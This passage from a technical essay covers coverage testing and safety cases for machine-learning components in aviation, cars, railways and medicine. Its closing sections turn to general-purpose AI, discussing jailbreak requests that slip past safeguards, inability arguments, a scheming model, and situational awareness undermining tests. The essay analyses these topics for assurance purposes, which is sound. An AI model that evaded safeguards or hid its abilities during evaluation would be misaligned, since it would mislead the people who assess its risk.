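| Night, rain | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.31% |

One image per cell gives full coverage, and the detector has a 79% chance of passing all three tests even though its real failure rate of 1.31% is above the limit. Rainy nights make up a twentieth of the shuttle's use but cause about three-quarters of its failures, so they are the best place to start lowering the rate. Halving the failure rate on rainy nights through more training would lower the total to 0.81%, and using a runtime monitor to keep the shuttle parked on those nights would lower it to 0.33%. The total also depends on the weather, and would be 2.30% with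 the same detector if rainy nights doubled to 10% of use and daytime fell to 75%.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use a similar sum but update it with data from the field. The component can run in shadow mode, processing real inputs without controlling the vehicle. Each situation, such as a windy night without rain, has its own failure rate and its own uncertainty. In the usual setting for a pass-or-fail result, the uncertainty after $r$ observations is $2/(r+2)$. It starts at 1, falls to 0.67 after one test and reaches 0.002 after 998, and this distinguishes a situation with one passed test from a well-tested one. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects people and other objects in driving images. The method exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

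### Experiments with the cell-based model

The cells in Dong and colleagues' experiments are much smaller than those of an ODD. Each is a region of the network's inputs small enough that every input in it should have the same correct answer. The researchers estimate each cell's probability by placing kernels around recorded data, much as DLR does to derive an ODD. They then test random inputs in each cell to find its failure rate, and add up the results along with their uncertainties.

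The researchers' first example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes, like red and green traffic lights. Points from different classes are at least 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. They also created two data sets.

| Data set | Error on an ordinary test set | Average over cells, equal weights | Average over cells, weighted by use |
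|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens challenge, weighting raises the estimate by almost two-thirds, because many inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

The estimates are all lower than the ordinary test error, probably because of how the method handles cells that contain no recorded data. It treats the network's own majority answer in such a cell as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. This would explain why, in the table, the test error is almost ten times the weighted estimate for the sparse data, which would leave many cells empty, but only one and a half times the estimate for the dense data. Dong and colleagues take the low estimates as a sign that the networks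 are robust, though they acknowledge that treating the majority answer as correct is a strong assumption if the network has whole regions of failure. Developers should be suspicious of an estimate far below the error rate on a representative test set.

The published upper limits also need checking. For the Siemens challenge, the 97.5% limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula gives this value only if the figures labelled as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit should be about 0.88%.

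Images have too many possible cells to test, so the researchers compress the images with an autoencoder, estimate the profile from the compressed versions, and test a random sample of small regions. For handwritten digits, weighting by use gave a much lower failure rate. For small photographs it made little difference, because the estimated profile was flatter.

Dong and colleagues also trained versions of the networks on adversarial examples. This reduced the estimated failure rate for photographs, even though the ordinary test error rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. It also helped in a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks. But on a real wheeled robot that detects traffic signs, the same training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that it may have made the detector less reliable. A network can give the same answer throughout a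 small region of inputs and still be wrong, so robustness improves reliability only if the answer is correct.

### Evidence about what the tests did not reach

Four other kinds of evidence can fill gaps that coverage leaves, but each depends on an extra assumption.

| Evidence | Gap that it helps to fill | Assumption that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bound | Performance on inputs outside the data | Future inputs follow the same distribution as the data |
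| Robustness test | Inputs close to a tested one | The correct answer stays the same nearby, and the disturbances are realistic |
| Formal verification | Every input in a defined region | The mathematical description of the region and the requirement matches reality |
| Fault injection | Tests that reach a cell but would not reveal a fault | The inserted faults resemble real ones |

Objective LM-04 in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* asks developers for generalisation bounds. One classic bound holds with probability $1-\delta$:

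$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d_{vc}\,\log(2N/d_{vc}) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

$G$ is the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in use, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $d_{vc}$ is the VC dimension, which measures how complex a pattern the type of model can fit. For a simple model with a VC dimension of 10 and a million examples, the 95% bound on $G$ is 1.1 percentage points. For a network with a VC dimension of one million and the same data, the bound is 83 points, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples. Figures like these are why EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

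EASA suggests that developers can instead calculate a bound from test results. This bound does not depend on the size of the network, but it requires a large test set. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard formula called Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the measured and the true error to 1.2 percentage points. That is much tighter, but still far too loose to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Counting failures directly, as in the calculation with 2,995 tests, works better when failures are rare. Developers may face the same problem under the formal rules, since EASA is basing its rulemaking on this guidance.

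Robustness tests turn one test into many by adding disturbances such as sensor noise. Older methods only check whether any nearby input makes the network fail. Dong and colleagues prefer to estimate the share of nearby inputs that do, because that share can be used directly in the sum over cells. They cite research on real image data sets in which images with different correct answers differed by at least three to seven times the size of the disturbances usually used in robustness studies. It is therefore plausible to assume that small disturbances leave the correct answer unchanged. But these tests cannot replace images from a missing cell, because adding noise to a picture of a dry night does not turn it into a picture of a rainy one.

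Formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a region, which no number of tests can do, but the regions that current methods can verify may be smaller than a cell. If a proof covers 90% of a cell's width along each parameter, it covers 59% of the cell's volume when there are five parameters, and practically none of it when the parameters are the 10,000 pixels of a small greyscale image. A developer can cautiously count the unproved part as failing, but for images the resulting failure rate would be close to 100%.

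Partial proofs are more useful when combined with random tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* develops this idea for conventional software, using exact reasoning for some regions of the input and sampling for the rest. If proofs cover 90% of a component's operational profile, the overall failure rate stays below 1 in 1,000 as long as the rate in the remaining 10% is below 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is this low takes only 299 failure-free tests drawn from that 10%, a tenth of the original number.

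Fault injection checks the tests themselves. In Voas's model, which Stefani and colleagues cite, a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault alters the internal state, and that change alters the output. Almost any input to a neural network meets the first condition. A faulty weight might lower the detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.6, but if the threshold for reporting a pedestrian is 0.5, the test still passes.

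To find out how often this happens, developers can use mutation testing, in which they deliberately insert faults and count how many the tests expose. They can alter the data, architecture or settings before training, or change the weights or structure of a trained model, according to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025). *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) lists tools that can insert between 5 and 24 types of fault. DeepCrime, the tool with 24, has produced a collection of 850 faulty models for tasks such as recognising speakers and steering a car.

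*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that DeepCrime decides whether a model is faulty by comparing its test accuracy with the original model's. This comparison can miss a fault that affects only a rare condition. Suppose the shuttle's developers remove every snowy-night image from the training data and retrain the detector. Only three of the 600 images in the proportional test set show snowy nights. Even if the new detector fails on all three, its accuracy drops by at most half a percentage point, which could easily pass for normal variation between training runs. To expose the fault, the developers would need more snowy-night test images and a separate score for that cell.

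## How cars, railways, medicine and general-purpose AI use these pipelines

Carmakers, railways and hospitals also have to show that learned components are safe, and developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to write safety cases. Each field needs a development process, a definition of what the data and tests must cover, someone to judge the safety case, and other evidence where coverage is not enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes safety cases as well established in the nuclear, railway and medical industries, whereas EASA's guidance on machine learning did not then explicitly mention them.

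### Cars: three standards and a traffic sign

Three international standards apply to a learned component in a car. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a function is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers problems specific to machine learning, including gaps in the training data. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) combines the three into one lifecycle, because developers who follow them separately may duplicate work or apply inconsistent safety practices.

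In this lifecycle, developers refine the ODD from the whole car down to each component. One such component is a neural network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, which saves the cost of a physical sensor. The car's ODD might include steep hills and freezing weather, so the network's developers need to know which motor speeds, currents and voltages these conditions produce.

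Hawkins (2025) applies the newest standard, ISO/PAS 8800, to a traffic-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a British Standards Institution guide. The guide uses the same stop-sign requirements and six features as the AMLAS example by Paterson and colleagues.

| Phase | What developers produce | Traffic-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | A description of the possible inputs, the requirements, and a list of known weaknesses | Find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
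| Design | A justified choice of model, and measures that limit the effect of its errors | A network that starts from the weights of an automated lorry's detector |
| Data | Data requirements linked to the safety requirements, and an analysis of how gaps could cause harm | About 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 kinds of sign |
| Verification and validation | Tests with pass criteria, first on the component and then on the whole system | New images from people who did not develop the network, with extra fog, darkness and hidden signs |

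Developers describe both the road environment and the technical properties of the input images, such as size and resolution. The technical description helps them handle faults that a list of weather conditions would leave out. A conventional program can reject an image that is too dark or comes from a damaged camera, and the car can then switch to a safe state.

In the guide, completeness means that the images of every kind of sign include the six features. With 43 kinds of sign, the 1,728 combinations of features become 74,304, before the developers exclude any impossible ones. The original collection has only about 52,000 images, so even if every image showed a different combination, 30% of the combinations would have no image. The developers fill gaps with synthetic images. They use simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and they check a random sample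 of the AI-generated images. Their coverage therefore depends partly on how realistic the synthetic images are.

The safety argument also depends on the rest of the car. The detector may report a nonexistent stop sign in up to 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that allows about 18 false reports a minute, and a car that braked for each one would be dangerous. The car therefore tracks objects over time, and its designers decide how many detections it needs before it responds. If errors in neighbouring frames were independent, requiring three detections in a row would mean the car responded to a false sign only about once every nine hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may cause a false report in every frame, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

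ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any part of the input space where the component does not meet its requirements, which in the example is fog above a level of 0.5. The guide's aim is for the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, so the developers also need to know how well people recognise signs at that level.

### From single images to driving scenarios

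A grid of light, weather and damage describes single images, but many driving hazards depend on the order and timing of events. ISO 21448 therefore uses scenarios, which are short sequences of events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Developers look for triggering conditions that expose a weakness in the car, then change its design or restrict its use.

Suppose the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop. That leaves about 0.2 seconds, or six frames, to detect the pedestrian. If the car waits for ten detections before braking, it hits the pedestrian at about 19 kilometres per hour, even if the detector is right in every frame and would get a perfect score in tests on single images.

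Scenarios have too many parameters for testers to try every combination. Testers can cluster similar scenarios, as Weissensteiner and colleagues do, but the clusters have to be narrow where a small change alters the outcome. If the car in the example brakes after six frames, it stops in time for a pedestrian 16 metres ahead but not for one 14 metres ahead, so testers could miss the failure if one cluster contained both distances.

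SafeTRANS, a German transport-safety network, points out that the new UN rules for automated driving set requirements for manufacturers' processes as well as for vehicles, so an assessor has to examine both. Courts may also become involved after an accident. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a defensible safety argument as a precondition for facing liability cases, and proposes that manufacturers develop the argument and the car together from the earliest stages.

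Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that automated driving lacked explicit requirements for safety-case arguments. They propose separate arguments about the product, the development process, compliance with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the safety case itself. Under this structure, a coverage figure would support the argument about the product, and the developers would have to justify their choice of grid in the argument about the context.

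### The Safe AI Engineering project

The German project Safe AI Engineering is trying to turn the car standards into a method that approval authorities can use. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, it runs from March 2025 to February 2028 and has 24 partners, including Bosch, Mercedes-Benz, the testing company TÜV AI.Lab and the federal institute for road research. DLR's *Safe AI Engineering* gives the budget as €34.5 million, half of it public funding.

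The project's example is a network that recognises pedestrians. The partners test their methods in three use cases, which progress from static scenes to complex moving traffic, with both real and synthetic data. They also want to standardise the data so that developers can reuse them for other systems. This could save a lot of money, but each new user would have to check coverage again, because images from a roof camera may not represent those from a camera behind the windscreen.

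Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, is writing the safety requirements as design contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The pedestrian detector might guarantee to find 99% of people within 40 metres when the lens is clean and the fog is light. Engineers then know what the rest of the car must check, and testers know which conditions to cover.

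The project's public descriptions give plans for the pedestrian detector but no test results. IAA TRANSPORTATION's *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event* announced talks and demonstrations of the latest research in Hannover on 16 September 2026. The project's publications include *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), which is about measuring confidence in a safety argument.

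In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) show how confidence in a safety argument could change during operation. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones in simulated roadworks. Before operation, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The researchers express their confidence in its performance as a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

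The uncertainty is low because the network was tested on many cones. It would be just as low if all 2,440 cones had stood in bright sunshine. Herd and Heinemann therefore add some uncertainty to allow for doubts about data quality. Coverage could be used to decide how much to add.

During operation, a monitor checks what share of the nearby cones the network misses in each frame. Herd and Heinemann use a rule that moves belief to disbelief as soon as the monitor finds a violation, and raises confidence gradually when it finds none. Simply adding the new results to the old ones would change confidence too slowly. Failures in 40 of the next 50 observations would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.941. An assessor should treat the rule's output as a warning signal, not as an estimated failure rate. The simulation gives the monitor the position of every cone, but in a real car the monitor would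 need another source of information, such as a second sensor.

### Railways: a pipeline for driverless trains

A driverless train on an ordinary line has to recognise people, animals and objects on the track. The German research project safe.trAIn developed a pipeline for a detector to do this on a regional train. In a presentation, safe.trAIn (2025) listed the main obstacles, including the lack of a railway safety standard for AI-based perception, unclear requirements for assessing it, and a lack of established tools.

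*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) explains how the pipeline combines existing methods. EN 50126, a general railway standard, supplies the steps for engineering the train and assessing its safety. AMLAS and an ISO standard supply the steps for handling data and training the model. An independent assessor reviews the safety case before the train enters service, and the operator monitors the train afterwards. As in DLR's pipeline, developers repeat the cycle when they improve the system. Software generates much of the evidence, but experts still have to interpret some results.

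The project organised its safety argument around a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are problems specific to AI that could make the train less safe. For each concern, the developers set goals for their train, turn these into checkable requirements, and choose how to check them. For example, the concern about inaccurate labels could lead to a requirement that no more than 1% of the boxes around people are wrong in a random sample. Experts often have to choose such limits by judgement, because it may be unclear how much a single concern affects the safety of the whole train.

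| How the project dealt with the concern | Examples | Number of concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and analyses of the model | Lack of robustness, overfitting | 3 |
| Checks on the data | Inaccurate labels, poor representation | 4 |
| Reviews, documents and established engineering practice | Inadequate ODD, untrustworthy data source | 8 |
| Tests on the target hardware or in the field | Slow hardware, unsuitable data in operation | 2 |
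| Not demonstrated | Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | 4 |
| Considered irrelevant | Changes in what counts as an obstacle | 1 |

The project's four unresolved concerns limit what a coverage figure can establish. According to DIN, the German standards body, the project validated its fully automated system in a virtual test field. Suppose real images fill 400 of the ODD's 1,000 cells and synthetic images fill the other 600. Coverage is 100%, but 60% of it depends on the synthetic images being realistic enough. Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project could not demonstrate that its synthetic images met this condition. Developers should therefore report separately how much of the ODD is covered by real data and how much by synthetic data.

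Zeller and Schnitzer exclude changing obstacles, arguing that obstacles will not change significantly because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is reasonable for people, but new kinds of vehicle or equipment could appear near the tracks during the decades a train is in service.

A list of concerns gives reviewers a clear starting point, but it can have gaps, as an ODD can. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend adding concerns specific to each use. They chose an approach based on concerns partly because an AMLAS safety case for a car's emergency brake was huge even with a very restricted ODD, and they could not tell whether the safety case was complete. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through three of the concerns for the train in more detail.

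Common descriptions of the ODD would make railway safety cases easier to compare. VDE, a German engineering association, started a specification for them during the project. Developers could combine it with Wiesbrock's method for assigning probabilities to types of track.

Railways can also rely on evidence from outside the neural network. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes two monitors for a train that uses an AI detector. One is a formal model that acts as a safety shield for the steering system and can catch objects the detector misses. The other checks the detector for false reports.

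Operators can reduce the risk further by limiting where and how the train runs. *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* (Global Railway Review, 2026) reports a driverless demonstration on an open railway network, in which a train prepared itself for service and drove to and from its parking place. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German railway digitalisation programme, says the project is limited to 40 kilometres per hour and carries no passengers. With the same braking force, a train at 40 kilometres per hour stops in a ninth of the distance it would need at 120, so its detector can have a much shorter range.

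### Medicine: patient groups and hospitals

In medicine, the conditions to cover include the patients themselves. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to treat sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. The AI Clinician learned from hospital records by reinforcement learning, with patients' survival after 90 days as its reward.

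Doctors disagree on the best treatment for sepsis, so the researchers could not test whether the system gave the right dose. Instead, they asked experts which decisions would clearly be dangerous and used the answers to define four hazards.

| Hazardous decision | Share of records where it could arise | How often doctors made it in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for low blood pressure | 3.0% | 53.7% |
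| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| No fluids despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 0.07% | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluids despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 1.0% | 37.4% |

In three of the four situations, the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors had made. The difference was not statistically significant in the third situation in the table, which had only 661 of the 984,269 records. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty for each hazardous decision. In total, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained system recommended 18,929, which was 12% fewer than the doctors.

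These totals come from the system's training data, so they do not show how it would treat new patients. The researchers also did not assess whether its advice would have saved lives. They describe the system as a proof of concept and list hazards they still need to add, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

Some patient groups also distort the results. Doctors may deliberately leave low blood pressure untreated in a patient who is close to death. After some kinds of brain haemorrhage, they may raise blood pressure to an unusually high level. Both decisions count as hazardous in the study, although they may be correct. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but they expect that some remained.

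Doctors made 15,630 hazardous decisions of the first kind in the table. If a tenth of these were deliberate and correct, the doctors' total would be too high by 1,563, which is more than the difference of 1,410 between the doctors and the original system. The system's total would change too, so we can't know the result of the comparison without identifying these patients. This is another case of a missing parameter, because two patients with the same blood pressure may need opposite treatment.

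Coverage also depends on which hospitals supply the data. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the AI Clinician learned from 17,083 patients in a database covering six intensive care units in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Suppose developers divide patients into eight groups and want to use a system in ten hospitals. If their data come from one hospital and include all eight groups, they cover 100% of the groups but only 10% of the 80 combinations of group and hospital. Other hospitals may have different patients, equipment and habits, and treatment may have changed since 2012.

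A system that recommends treatment also needs records of similar patients who were treated differently. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 treatment options, which gives 18,750 combinations. Even records that cover every state may contain little evidence of what the highest dose would do to patients who do not seem to need it, because doctors rarely give it to them.

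*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes two warning systems that show why testing at other sites matters. Many hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, but an independent evaluation found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Researchers tested another system, TREWS, at several sites with more than 590,000 patient visits. Among patients with an alert, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors responded within three hours. This result is stronger evidence than a test on old records, but patients who got a quick response may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

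Medical device regulators decide whether an AI system that advises on treatment may enter the market, and doctors decide whether to follow its advice. Festor and colleagues offer their study as an example that could inform regulators. It is not a complete safety case, because the project did not cover data management or testing in hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that most evidence on AI for fluid treatment is still retrospective, and that unsupervised use requires stronger evidence. Until that evidence exists, much of the safety argument has to depend on the doctor's judgement.

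### Why general-purpose models have no fixed ODD

Coverage is hard to measure for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, mainly because they have no single task. Even a small photograph has too many possible versions to test, but the developers of a pedestrian detector can still divide its ODD by conditions such as light and weather, because they know which conditions matter for its task. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, and its users decide what to use it for. A person's age may matter when the model answers a medical question but not when it corrects a spreadsheet, and no list of tasks is ever complete because users keep finding new ones.

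How often each condition occurs can also change, because people who want help with a cyberattack may search for a request that gets past a model's safeguards and then share it. Fog, by contrast, does not become more common because a detector handles it badly. If one request in a million works, a test of 2,995 random requests has a 99.7% chance of including none that work, but anyone who learns the wording of one can use it on the first attempt.

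Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that developers should define an operating domain even for general-purpose AI. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, and Khlaaf sees no reason to start with the much harder problem of assessing an AI model for every possible task. Khlaaf recommends assessing each intended use separately, because the same error can have different causes and consequences in different applications.

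Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing the domain: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm may arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and assets such as money or data. Assessors work through the combinations to find hazards, then rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. For example, a skin cancer detector trained on too few images of darker skin may miss cancers in patients with darker skin.

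The main entries in Khlaaf's five lists give more than 100,000 combinations. Restricting the application to health leaves about 6,400, many of which an assessor could quickly dismiss. But these categories are too broad to divide into test cells. For example, an assessor can cover the combination of health, training data and race by considering what might go wrong, without running any tests.

A developer needs narrower parameters for testing. For an assistant that summarises hospital discharge letters, these might include the letter's language, its length and the number of drugs it mentions. A monitor could then reject requests that fall outside these parameters. This is practical for a company that sells one product, but less so for one that sells access to a model with thousands of unplanned uses. Assessing intended uses also does not cover deliberate misuse unless the assessors add it.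 Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating the likelihood of AI failures is an open problem.

### Arguing from capabilities and safeguards

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accept that many people will use a model in open-ended ways, and limit the safety case to catastrophic harm. In their illustration, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. Operating experience alone could not establish such a low rate. The calculation that gives 2,995 tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

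Developers of general-purpose AI can make an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Experts identify the abilities a catastrophe would require and set a limit for each, and the developers test whether the model stays below these limits. If the model exceeds one, the developers need a different argument, such as that safeguards will prevent misuse or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems.

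The illustration also leaves a margin for the model to improve through a year of better prompts and supporting software, and through some additional training. Once improvements use up this margin, the developers have to write a new safety case. An independent reviewer should examine each case before the company's board or a regulator decides on it.

Khlaaf addresses different risks from Buhl and colleagues, so their approaches can be used together. A model shown to be unable to help build a biological weapon may still summarise drug doses incorrectly. A safe medical assistant may also contain a model that is dangerous when used without the assistant's restrictions.

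Both approaches require a clear description of the system. Barrett and colleagues found important gaps in this description in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. The case had no definition of severe harm, and it was unclear whether it covered people misusing a scheming model.

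The reviewers also questioned how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind tests its models at intervals and, if a model stays below an alert threshold, assumes that new models will remain below the danger level until the next test. But the company is working to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the case, including a model's awareness of its own situation, because they also make the model more useful. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

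### What coverage of evaluations could mean

For an inability argument, developers could list the ways a model might cause severe harm and the abilities each would require. Coverage would be the share of these abilities they have tested. They would also have to try different prompts, tools and forms of additional training, since a poorly designed test can miss an ability the model has.

One failed attempt at a task is weak evidence that a model cannot do it. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 95% chance of failing a single attempt and a 60% chance of failing ten in a row. A user who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. The best result across all attempts therefore matters more than the average when arguing that a model cannot do a task.

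To support an argument about safeguards, developers could build a grid of harmful requests with, for example, ten topics, five attack methods and eight languages, which makes 400 cells. Tests in English alone would cover 50 cells, or 12.5%. If the safeguards block 99.9% of requests in 399 cells and only 50% in the last, they block 99.8% on average across the cells, but an attacker who finds the weak cell will succeed half the time.

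They could also borrow the Type II measure from automated driving and check how much of the model's use fits their list of tasks. If 8% of conversations fit no category, the list needs revising. All these percentages measure coverage of a list that people have written, and new attacks or uses can make that list outdated. A coverage figure for a general-purpose model should therefore come with the date and version of the list and the version of the model and its tools.

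### How far one pipeline can serve every field

| Field | Process | Who judges the case | What needs covering | What else carries the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA's W-shaped process | Certification authority | The learned component's ODD | Limits on critical uses, monitors, pilots |
| Cars | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Approval authorities, and possibly courts | Road conditions, objects and scenarios | Other sensors, tracking over time, monitoring |
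| Railways | The safe.trAIn process | Independent assessor | The rail ODD and known AI safety concerns | Formal models, monitors, low speeds |
| Medicine | AMLAS, in the sepsis study | Medical device regulators | Patient groups, hospitals, treatments and hazards | Doctors' judgement, clinical studies |
| General-purpose models | Assessment of each use, or a safety case for catastrophic risk | Outside reviewers, then the company's board or a regulator | Harms, abilities, attacks and uses | Lack of dangerous abilities, safeguards, time limits |

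The processes have much in common. Developers define the use, look for hazards, set requirements, test on independent data and monitor the system in service. This similarity is some evidence that a single pipeline could work in many fields, but the fields did not all develop their processes independently. The sepsis study applies AMLAS, safe.trAIn bases its machine-learning steps on it, and Hawkins, who wrote the ISO/PAS 8800 guide, is one of the creators of AMLAS.

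Some parts of a pipeline should transfer well between fields, including version control, records of where data came from, and rules that keep test data separate from training data, but the safety requirements do not transfer. Zeller and Schnitzer note that even ISO/PAS 8800, which covers only road vehicles, does not specify the safety requirements that an AI system must meet. The fields also differ in how easily testers can recognise a correct answer. Testers can establish whether a stop sign is present, but experts may disagree about the right dose of fluid for a patient, and covering more patients will not resolve that disagreement.

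There is little evidence of how well complete pipelines work in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of methods for making AI systems safer, fairer or more accountable in service. Many of the studies proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested it in realistic conditions. The methods often detected or documented one problem without connecting the results to the rest of development.

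There is therefore a good case for these fields to share a sequence of stages and records, but only a weak case for a shared coverage target, because 95% coverage could refer to weather conditions for a train, patient groups for a hospital or types of attack for a chatbot. General-purpose models fit the sequence best once a company has chosen a specific use. A hospital that builds a sepsis adviser on such a model could define its own patient groups and test the adviser on them, but it would have to repeat those tests whenever the model's developer released a new version.
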